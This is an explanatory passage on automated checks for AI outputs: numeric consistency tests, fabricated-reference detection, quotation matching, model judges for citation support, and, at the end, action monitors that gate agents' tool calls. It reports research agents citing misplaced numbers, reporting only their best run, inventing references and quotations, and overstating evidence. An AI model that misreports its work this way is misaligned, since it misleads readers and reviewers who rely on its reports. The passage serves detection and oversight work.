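Unstated assumptions matter even for a check that takes one line of arithmetic. The GRIM test, which Nicholas Brown and James Heathers published in 2017, asks whether a reported mean is possible. Suppose that 28 people answer a question in whole numbers and the paper gives their mean as 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. Since 5.19 × 28 = 145.32, the only candidates are 145 and 146:

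- 145 ÷ 28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18
- 146 ÷ 28 = 5.214, which rounds to 5.21

If a report gives a mean of 5.19 for 28 whole-number answers, something in it is wrong, because no set of 28 whole numbers has that mean. This test can't catch every wrong mean. With 28 answers, 28 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible means, so a wrong mean chosen at random would pass 28% of the time. With 100 or more answers, every two-decimal mean is possible and the test is useless. The test suited the four papers from a Cornell University food laboratory that *Statistical heartburn* examined, because almost all their means came from groups of fewer than 100 people.

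The mean of 5.19 would be possible if one of the 28 people skipped the question and the paper didn't mention it, because 140 ÷ 27 = 5.185. It would also be possible if the 28 people each answered three questions and the researchers averaged all 84 answers, because 436 ÷ 84 = 5.190. A failed GRIM test is a good reason to ask the researchers what they did. According to *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, the usual explanation is carelessness, and dishonesty is rare.

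### Wrong numbers in model-written financial text

Models make numerical errors that look plausible. In *FinVeriQA*, Mistral-7B reported a 6.83% rise in revenue when revenue had fallen 9.44%, from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion. A newer small model, Ministral 3 8B, often got the size of a change right but dropped the minus sign. A program catches both errors by recomputing the change, if it has the two original figures and compares signs as well as sizes.

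Larger models make such mistakes too. *CIFQA* (2026) gave several models financial questions that required a lot of calculation. GPT-5.3 got 54.95% of them wrong, Gemini 3 got 29.70% wrong and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16.34% wrong. The paper's own system does the arithmetic in ordinary code, and its best version got 4.46% wrong. Another version, built on a smaller model, got 31.19% wrong. Code did the arithmetic in both versions, so the difference probably comes from earlier steps, such as choosing the figures and the formula.

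A company's accounts offer many more relationships to check. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and net income must be the same wherever it appears. For *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) took the accounts of 43 large US companies and made 1,942 altered copies, each with one wrong figure. A program with 15 accounting rules caught 52.8% of the errors. It raised no false alarms on the originals, but Panda had prepared those so that the rules held exactly. At the tightest tolerance, whether the program caught an error depended on whether a rule covered the altered figure, and hardly at all on the size of the error.

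With more rules, 30 in all, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. One of the new rules required capital expenditure to equal the total cash flow from investing. That total also includes acquisitions and sales of investments, which the data left out, so the rule flagged correct accounts.

Language models had a similar problem. Panda gave them a checklist of simplified accounting relationships, and in nine of 14 complete runs they wrongly flagged between 95% and 100% of the correct accounts. On a smaller test set, one model flagged no correct accounts and caught all the errors, but some of the altered figures were easy to spot because they had decimals while the others were whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, as they would be in real accounts, the same model caught 79.0% of the errors.

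### Wrong numbers in model-written research papers

AI agents can now run experiments and write up the results as research papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Beel and colleagues that found incorrect or invented numbers in four of seven such papers. Some errors can be detected from the paper alone. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that produced 166 papers, asks its reviewers to look for different values of the same quantity in the abstract, text and tables. Code can do part of that comparison if the quantities have clear labels.

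A number from the wrong experiment is harder to catch, because the agent may repeat it consistently throughout the paper. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values from the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The obvious check, searching the files for the number, accepted 87–95% of these misplaced values.

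Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a code check that also uses context. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the reported number, then scores each entry by how many words its label and file path share with the sentence or table heading in the paper. To guard against coincidental matches, it repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers. It certifies the claim only if the reported number's score is high enough and is higher than the scores of all the altered numbers.

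One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The checker found 0.87487 in a result file under almost the same name and certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the checker didn't certify the claim. Human reviewers agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

Of the 85 claims the checker certified, people judged 78 traceable to the right result. The checker certified only about 23% of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so an uncertified claim is unresolved and needs human review. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misplaced numbers.

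Even a correctly traced number can mislead if the agent ran many experiments and reported only the best one. *Beyond fabrication* checks where a number came from, not whether the experiment was sound. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), model judges given only the finished paper performed close to chance at detecting this kind of selection and other hidden faults. They did much better when given the agent's logs and code, which let them compare the reported result with all the results the agent obtained.

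## Checking that cited sources and quotations exist

An invented reference can look exactly like a real one, so a program has to look up each reference. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. Of the answers from the five models released in 2026, 35.3% had titles that matched no paper in any of four databases. The models had no web search, and models that search before answering may do better.

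### Looking up a reference

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, gives a full procedure for checking a paper's reference list:

1. **Parse the reference.** Software separates the title, the authors and any identifier, such as a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for an article.
2. **Resolve the identifier.** The program looks up the DOI and retrieves the title registered under it.
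3. **Compare the titles.** If they are at least 85% similar, the work exists. If they are less than 50% similar, the DOI probably belongs to something else.
4. **Search other databases.** If the identifier doesn't confirm the reference, the program searches Crossref, a large DOI registry, and OpenAlex, an open index of research.
5. **Compare the authors.** For references that are still in doubt, the program compares the surnames in the closest record with those in the citation. Topaz and colleagues also compare the journal and the year.
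6. **Return a result.** The program returns "not found" only if every search finished. If one failed, it returns "not checked".

A reference that a search can't find may still be real. After a second round of searches, 138 references still had no match, and İlter judged only seven of them to be fabrications. Most of the others were real papers, or web pages and reports that the databases don't cover.

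To compare titles, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, use this formula:

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer title)

The number of edits is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one title into the other. Sakai and colleagues accept a similarity of 0.9 or above as a match, which allows for typos and scanning errors but also lets through some serious mistakes. For example, the made-up titles "Effect of aspirin on mortality in patients with heart failure" and "Effect of statins on mortality in patients with heart failure" differ by five edits in 61 characters, so their similarity is 0.92 and the program would treat them as the same paper. İlter's procedure guards against this by requiring every long word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record.

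### Bad parsing, mixed references and incomplete databases

İlter wrote the procedure after an earlier one wrongly flagged 939 citations as fabricated. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. The corrected version, from November, found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. The first program read references from PDF files converted to text. When the conversion dropped the space after a DOI, the program took the next words as part of the identifier, couldn't find it and labeled it as invented. It also mistook pieces of tables for references. Nine of the 13 real fabrications were in papers from which the program had extracted no references.

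Nine of the 13 also mixed details of a real work with false ones, and two of these included the real work's correct identifier. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) found the same pattern in computing education research, where 17 of 30 confirmed fakes paired a real title with at least some invented authors. One gave the correct title and DOI of "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" but credited it to three prominent researchers who hadn't written it. A program that resolved the DOI and compared only the titles would have accepted this reference.

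Comparing author names can expose a fabricated reference, but mismatches are common in genuine references too. Denny and colleagues examined 828 author mismatches by hand. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's database had garbled it, for example by dropping "et al." Another 188 were acceptable variations.

Databases are also incomplete. According to *CheckIfExist* (2026), which describes one of the checking tools, Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications, while OpenAlex covers more but its records vary in quality. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) let GPT-5.1 search several databases before judging a reference. The model caught 97% of the bad references but also flagged 48% of the good ones, because it tended to treat a reference's absence from any one database as evidence of fabrication.

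Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it or its details conflict with a record. If only one database lacks it, they recommend marking it as unresolved. They also tested a system in which an ordinary program settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. The best version caught 99% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the good ones. But they developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper bound.

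### Matching quotations

If a program has the source, it can search for the quoted words. An exact search would reject some honest quotations because of a line break or a different style of quotation mark, so checkers often try several levels of matching. *GRACE* (2026), which builds a set of questions about Canadian law, accepts a quotation at any of these levels:

- **Exact:** the same characters appear in the act.
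- **Normalized:** the text matches once the program ignores differences in spacing and bold or italic marks.
- **Cleaned:** the program also ignores quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation.
- **Assembled:** the quotation joins separate passages, each of which appears word for word.

The last level is useful in law because a writer may join the opening of a provision to the one subparagraph that applies.

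How strictly a program matches quotations to their source can change the results considerably. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested whether models quoted parents accurately. When the program ignored spacing, 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched the transcripts. Ignoring punctuation as well raised the share to 59.4%.

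Approximate matching goes further and allows some of the words to differ. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for assessing how new a paper's ideas are, uses the formula

similarity = 2M ÷ T

where M is the number of matching words and punctuation marks and T is the total number in both texts. In the refund case, the agent quoted 12 words from regulation 14. Suppose it had written "30 days" instead of "14 days". Eleven of the 12 words would still match, so the similarity to the real passage would be 22 ÷ 24, or 0.92. *OpenNovelty* counts a passage as matching from 0.6. Approximate matching is a good way to find the right passage, but a program should then compare numbers and words such as "not" exactly.

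A quotation can match its source exactly and still misrepresent it. For example, the words "later than 14 days after the package travel contract is terminated" appear in regulation 14, but they come directly after the word "not", so quoting them without it reverses the meaning.

The program should also search for the quotation on the cited page, not just in the whole document. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models would notice legal citations that pointed to the wrong page of the right case. Most of these citations came with a quotation. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page, so a simple text search would have caught the error.

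Developers can avoid much of this checking by having software, rather than the model, copy the quotation from the source. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that extracts the quoted text from a document the developer has supplied, so the quotation always points to a real passage.

Spoken words are harder to check, because a program can only return "unresolved" if there is no recording, transcript or written statement to search. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to a real person, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

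### Web links and software packages

A program can check a web link by requesting the page. If the server replies that the page doesn't exist, the model may have invented the address, or the page may have moved. An archived copy shows that the page once existed, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't. A request can also fail because the site blocks automated requests. If the page loads, the program should compare its title with the citation, because some sites return an error message or their home page for any unknown address.

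Software packages are ready-made components that programmers download by name from public registries. Each registry lists all of its own packages, so a missing name is strong evidence of a mistake unless the package comes from a private collection. A listed package can still be unsafe, because an attacker can register a name that models often invent and publish malicious code under it. Checking names against a list of approved packages gives better protection.

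### How many published citations are invented?

Two large audits in 2026 tried to measure how many invented references get into research papers. In the first, published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and others checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. Their program compared each reference with the record for its PubMed ID, which identifies an article in a medical database. If the two didn't match, the program searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated if none had it.

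CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The program was right about 91% of the references it flagged as fabricated. HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports that the audit left out the 23% of references without a PubMed ID. The audit also didn't estimate how many fabrications the program missed.

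Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched 111 million references from four collections of papers for titles that matched nothing in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. Typos, parsing errors and obscure sources had always left some titles unmatched, and the share of unmatched titles was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated that share as ordinary error and attributed the later increase to language models. They estimate that the four collections gained about 146,932 invented citations in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

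The two audits give very different figures even for the same archive. For PubMed Central, which holds the papers in the *Lancet* audit, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented citations in August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. Much of the gap probably comes from how each audit defines an invented citation. The *Lancet* audit could count only invented references that had a PubMed ID. Zhao and colleagues count anything that made more titles fail to match, which could include a change in the kinds of sources researchers cite. They consider their estimate conservative, but their method can't determine which individual references are fake.

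They also found that invented works are starting to appear in Google Scholar, because it creates entries for works that other papers cite. Their procedure accepts a title that several papers have cited, so a fake reference will pass if enough authors copy it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports a July 2026 test of five checking tools on 104 references from three documents. Badalova and Mayr had verified 71 of the references by hand and found problems in the other 33, including wrong authors, faulty DOIs and works they couldn't find. The last column below shows an estimate of each tool's precision if only 1% of references were bad, which isn't from their test.

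| Tool | Bad references flagged | Bad references missed | Good references accepted | Good references flagged | Precision at 1% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 37 | 34 | 1.9% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 51 | 20 | 1.9% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 43 | 28 | 2.2% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 18 | 53 | 1.0% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 35 | 36 | 1.9% |

RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 bad references, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. At those rates, if a journal ran it on 10,000 references, of which 100 were bad, it would flag about 97 of the bad ones and about 5,020 of the good ones. Only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

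The general formula is

precision = (r × p) ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of references that are bad, r is the share of bad references that the tool flags, and f is the share of good references that it flags. When p is small, f matters most. At 1% bad, even a tool that caught every bad reference could wrongly flag only about one good reference in 99 if half its flags were to be right.

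HalRef flagged about three quarters of both the good and the bad references, so its flags were no better than random picks. This may be because it is designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences. The test was also small, so another set of documents could give quite different rates.

RefChecker is more useful on text straight from a model. If 35.3% of references were bad, as in the answers Topaz and colleagues got from 2026 models, about half of the references it flagged would be bad.

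Developers sometimes publish only the share of fakes that a tool catches. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that its checker flagged 94 of 100 known fakes, but the test included no genuine references, so a program that flagged every reference would have caught all 100.

### Counting flags per paper

Sakai and colleagues had much better results with simple title matching. They extracted 741,656 citations from 17,842 papers at language-technology conferences, and their program flagged only 4,104 of them. It checked only citations that mentioned arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, or certain conferences. It had lists of the papers from those sources, so a missing title was stronger evidence that the cited paper didn't exist than it would be in a general search.

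They then checked the flagged papers by hand and found that the number of flags was a good guide to which papers contained a fake:

| Flagged citations in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 (77%) |

Parsing and matching errors rarely affect several references in the same paper, so a paper with four flags is worth checking first. But most of the 295 papers with fake references had only one or two flags. A conference that checked only papers with four or more flags would have found 59 (20%) of the 295.

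Conferences have therefore had people confirm the flags. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, found that its automated check of 2026 submissions often flagged genuine references, such as papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper before the conference rejected it. At ACL, the main language-technology conference, experts checked every flagged citation in the papers accepted for 2026, and the conference then rejected more than 100 of those papers.

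### Legal citations

A legal citation can be real and still be useless. The Free Law Project is a nonprofit that runs CourtListener, a free database of US court records. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) lists four kinds of mistake that AI makes in legal work and what catches each one:

| Mistake | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | The case doesn't exist | A lookup in CourtListener |
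| Misstated case | The case is real but doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| Bad law | A later court overturned the case or set it aside | A citator |
| Weak argument | The brief gives up a point that the client could have won | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

CourtListener's citation lookup compares each citation with the more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. The database is incomplete, so a person still needs to check the flagged citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which checked model-written citations in several fields, recorded legal citations that CourtListener couldn't match as unverifiable rather than fabricated.

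A citator is a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case. Commercial citators require paid subscriptions, but the Free Law Project is building a free one. A program can use a citator's records to flag an overturned case, but the result depends on whether the citator interpreted the later decisions correctly.

Neither tool can detect a misstated case. Regulation 14 and the quotation in the refund message would also pass a lookup, even though the regulation doesn't apply to that booking.

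## Checking that a source supports the claim made from it

A source supports a claim if it gives adequate grounds for the claim as worded. No fixed rule can check this in general, because the same fact can be stated in different words, and a small change of wording can make a claim too strong. If a study finds that a drug reduced headaches in adults under 40, the sentence "The drug reduced headaches" uses only words from the study but is broader than the finding. A policy that sets a 14-day deadline for refunds supports the sentence "You'll have your money within two weeks", although the two share almost no words. Developers therefore use a model for the final decision and code for the steps before it.

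### From text to verdict

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, describe a typical pipeline for checking research reports that a model has written from web searches:

1. **Split the text into claims (code).** A program removes formatting and divides the report into sentences. Some pipelines use a model to break sentences into smaller claims, which makes this step a judgment too.
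2. **Pair each claim with its source (code).** The program reads the citation marks. A citation at the end of a passage also counts for the uncited sentences before it.
3. **Fetch the source (code).** The program requests each page and records whether it loads.
4. **Check the topic (judgment).** A model judge reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it covers the same subject as the claim.
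5. **Check the support (judgment).** A judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the claim with the page. The claim fails if the page contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain.

Some developers use a classifier for the last step. This is a model, usually a small one, trained on many pairs of passages and claims that people have labeled. Like a model judge, it makes mistakes, so this step is still a judgment.

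Mistakes in early steps, such as splitting an answer into claims, carry through to the verdict. *GANDR* (2026) tested an auditor for AI-written legal answers. The auditor flagged 87.5% of the claims that people thought needed attention. But people labeled only the claims the system had split out, so the real figure may be lower if the system dropped any.

Pairing each claim with the right source matters even more. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analyzed conversations donated by users of four chatbots, along with test runs of the same companies' models. The citation right after a claim supported it only 30–46% of the time. Some of the other claims were supported by a different page that the answer cited. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer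 never cited. A pipeline that checks only the nearest citation would fail all of these claims. That is the right result for a reader who wants to follow the citation, but it doesn't show that the model made the claim up. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any page the search returned.

### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues ran their pipeline on reports from 14 models, using 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. The share of claims supported by the cited page was lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had one broken link in 2,159 checks, and 94% of its cited pages were on topic, but the judge found support for only 48% of its claims.

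They also varied how much searching two of the models could do, by capping the number of times each could use a tool:

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every depth, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic. A developer who monitored only those two measures would have missed a 62-percentage-point drop in support for GPT-5.4's claims.

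The exact scores are uncertain. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts, which is too few to measure its error rate precisely, and counting uncertain cases as failures lowers every score. The first row of the table is probably also based on few citations, since a model can't read many pages in two tool calls. But the same judge scored every depth, so its strictness alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

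Onweller and colleagues suggest that this happens because of information overload, since a model with more pages to combine is more likely to mix them up. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found something similar when they traced errors through three research systems in which agents pass material to one another. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of the sentences sampled, compared with 62% for an agent that condensed all the documents from a search.

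In one of these systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that wrote the final reports introduced 85% of their errors. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, sentences that its own inputs didn't support. The rest were citation errors, such as leaving out one of the sources a sentence relied on. Hirsch and colleagues then told the writing agent to avoid uncited information and gave it excerpts from the sources instead of another agent's notes, which raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points.

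### Claims that go further than the evidence

When a conclusion draws on many sources, some of the evidence may support it while the rest limits it, so a yes-or-no verdict is too crude. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a claim smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

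In one of their examples, a report concluded that generating images piece by piece looks more promising than diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion. The report cited a paper in which a piece-by-piece model called Emu3 beat a diffusion model in human ratings. A judge that looked only for support would find it in those ratings, but the same paper has a table in which Emu3 does worse than that diffusion model on an automated test.

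Their method therefore searches the cited documents twice. After a model has extracted a report's main conclusions, a second model collects evidence for each one, and a third collects anything that limits or contradicts it. Another step groups the evidence by topic so that findings on the same point sit side by side. GPT-5 then scores the claim by the smallest change that would make it faithful to the evidence:

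- **1:** no change
- **2:** add a caveat
- **3:** change something important, such as the scope or the level of confidence
- **4:** narrow the conclusion substantially or present it as mixed
- **5:** replace the conclusion

The study covered seven systems and four sets of questions. These are the results for the largest set, 65 questions about AI research:

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
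|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The two best systems and the judge, GPT-5, all come from OpenAI, so the judge may have favored them. Singha Roy and colleagues checked part of the ranking on 73 claims from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini. A human annotator and judges from Google and Anthropic all ranked the three in the same order as GPT-5 did. The percentages are less reliable than the order. The annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 had scored that high, and the other two judges were much harsher than GPT-5.

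This is partly because the models seldom read what they cite. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the other pages, they relied on search results, which for Luna were excerpts of about 585 characters. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

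Code can help check whether a source supports a claim, because a log of the agent's tool use records which pages it opened. A wrapper around the agent could flag every claim that cites an unopened page. The source might still support a flagged claim, but a reviewer could check flagged claims first.

### A real quotation for the wrong booking

The refund message goes further than its source in a simpler way, by applying a rule about package travel to a hotel booking. A judge given only the message and regulation 14 could easily miss this, because the definition of a package is in another regulation and the booking details are in the company's records.

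*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, scores each citation separately for existence, fidelity (whether the report represents the source accurately) and applicability (whether the source applies to the point at hand). The refund message passes the first two tests and fails the third. The benchmark's judge agreed well with a legal expert, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

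The company could also settle this question in code. Once a lawyer has decided what counts as a package, a program can count the types of travel service in the booking record and reject any citation of regulation 14 for a booking with only one. A person still has to make a judgment, but only once, when writing the rule, and can review it carefully.

### How often judges agree with people

Agreement between model judges and people varies widely across recent tests. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compared clinical claims with the quotations offered for them, and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) checked claims in AI search answers. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked 15 researchers whether citations fully supported 80 claims from AI-written reports. The table gives exact agreement on the label:

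| Test | What the labels record | Judge and people agree | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | Whether a page supports a claim | 93% | Not given |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Full, partial or no support | 89–91% | 91% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Whether a source supports a claim | 80–95% | 88% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Type of support error, if any | 76% | Kappa of 0.71 |
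| Hwang and colleagues | Full support or not | 69% | Not given |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Smoothing, from 1 to 5 | 56% | 58% |
| *GANDR* | Four kinds of verdict on legal claims | 46% | 89% |

Model judges do best on short claims with simple labels. On smoothing, the judge agreed with one annotator about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other, and 93% of its scores were within one point. The *GANDR* auditor was much worse than people at choosing the exact label, but 80% of the claims it flagged needed attention. Its verdicts are more useful for deciding what a lawyer should read than for identifying what is wrong.

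Judges also err in different directions. In the test by Hwang and colleagues, the judge was more lenient in 85% of disagreements, but in *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge was stricter than the annotators in every disagreement. A developer therefore has to measure whether a particular judge tends to be too lenient or too strict.

Some disagreements have no clear right answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reviewed 1,749 items from tests of fact-checking models and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. Some depended on knowledge missing from the document, such as that H<sub>2</sub>O is water, and others on how much rounding to allow. These items were common enough to change which models ranked highest. In *Peerify* (2026), which checks statements from peer reviews against the papers under review, about 40% of the labels needed a third person to break a tie, slightly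 more often for factual statements than for opinions. A pipeline should therefore let the judge return "unresolved", as a sound code check does.

### Why more judges add little

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several and take a majority vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide, for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as the correct answer for each pair.

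The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. Ambiguous pairs could explain some of the shared errors, but differences in how much people disagreed accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall.

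Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. They were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8, but the weaker models were wrong more often, and the panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%).

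Changing the kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two commercial decision models, a cheaper alternative to language-model judges, and found that their errors tended to fall on the same cases. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share.

### Calibrating a judge

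Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to use such a set. People label a sample of claims, the judge rates the same claims, and the developer calculates two rates: s, the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and u, the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. If the judge then accepts a share a of some new claims, the estimate of the share that really have support is

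true share = (a − u) ÷ (s − u)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. If it accepts 60% of a model's claims, the estimated share that are supported is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. If it accepts 84% of another model's claims, the estimate is 90%. The raw score therefore overstates the weaker model's performance and understates the stronger one's.

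The number of labeled claims limits how precise the estimate can be. With 100 labeled claims of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around that 50% runs from about 41% to 59%, no matter how many claims the judge then rates. Halving the interval takes about four times as many labels. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten claims of each kind first, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

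Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate whenever most answers are correct. If 90% of claims have support, a judge that accepts all of them is right 90% of the time but catches none of the unsupported ones. For that judge, s and u are equal, so the formula divides by zero.

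A developer can reuse the labels for another model only if s and u stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats this as an assumption, but that assumption could easily be wrong if the new model makes subtler mistakes. Replacing the judge is easier, because the new judge can rate the claims that people have already labeled.

The formula corrects the total but can't correct individual verdicts. In the 50% example, the judge accepts 45 supported and 15 unsupported claims out of every 100, so a quarter of the claims that pass have no support. If the wrapper relies on the judge to decide which outputs to release, readers will see those unsupported claims.

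### Support and truth

A supported claim can be false, because its source may be wrong. Suppose the travel company's help page gives the cancellation fee as 15%, but the company cut the fee to 10% last month. A message that cites the page for a 15% fee is fully supported but gives the customer the wrong figure. A claim can also be true but unsupported, as when a writer cites a page that doesn't mention it.

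Claims that are supported by their sources also tend to be more accurate. Amani and colleagues had a model judge rate the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's claims out of 5. Claims supported by the nearest citation averaged 3.47, and claims with no support in any page the search had returned averaged 2.84. But a support check can't detect that a source is outdated or disputed, or that the writer picked it because it was the only one that agreed. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *DeepFact* that checking a research report means comparing its claims with the wider literature as well as with the sources it cites.

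### Why developers still use model judges

Checking a claim against the wider literature is slow. Huang and colleagues note that one difficult claim can take an expert hours to verify and that a report may contain hundreds. Checking claims against their cited sources is quicker, but few organizations could pay people to do it for every output.

People also make mistakes when checking claims. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Then, over four rounds, models proposed verdicts with evidence and the specialists decided whether to accept them. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Deciding whether a single cited page supports a claim is easier, so specialists would probably score above 60.8% on that task without help.

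This favors having a judge read every claim and quote the passages it relied on, while people review the doubtful cases. Code can check part of the judge's work. In the pipeline that Hirsch and colleagues built, code checks that each passage the judge offers as evidence appears word for word in the material it was given, and the judge has to try again if one doesn't.

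## Checking that an agent stays within its permissions

If an agent pays the wrong account, the company may never recover the money. Developers therefore put an action monitor between the agent and its tools to check each action before it happens. The monitor can enforce some rules exactly, but it can't check whether a permitted action is the right one.

### How an action monitor decides

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe the process in three steps:

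1. **Propose.** The model picks an action from a fixed list and fills in its fields. A refund request might have fields for the booking, the amount and the payee.
2. **Decide.** An ordinary program compares the request with the rules and returns "allow" or "deny".
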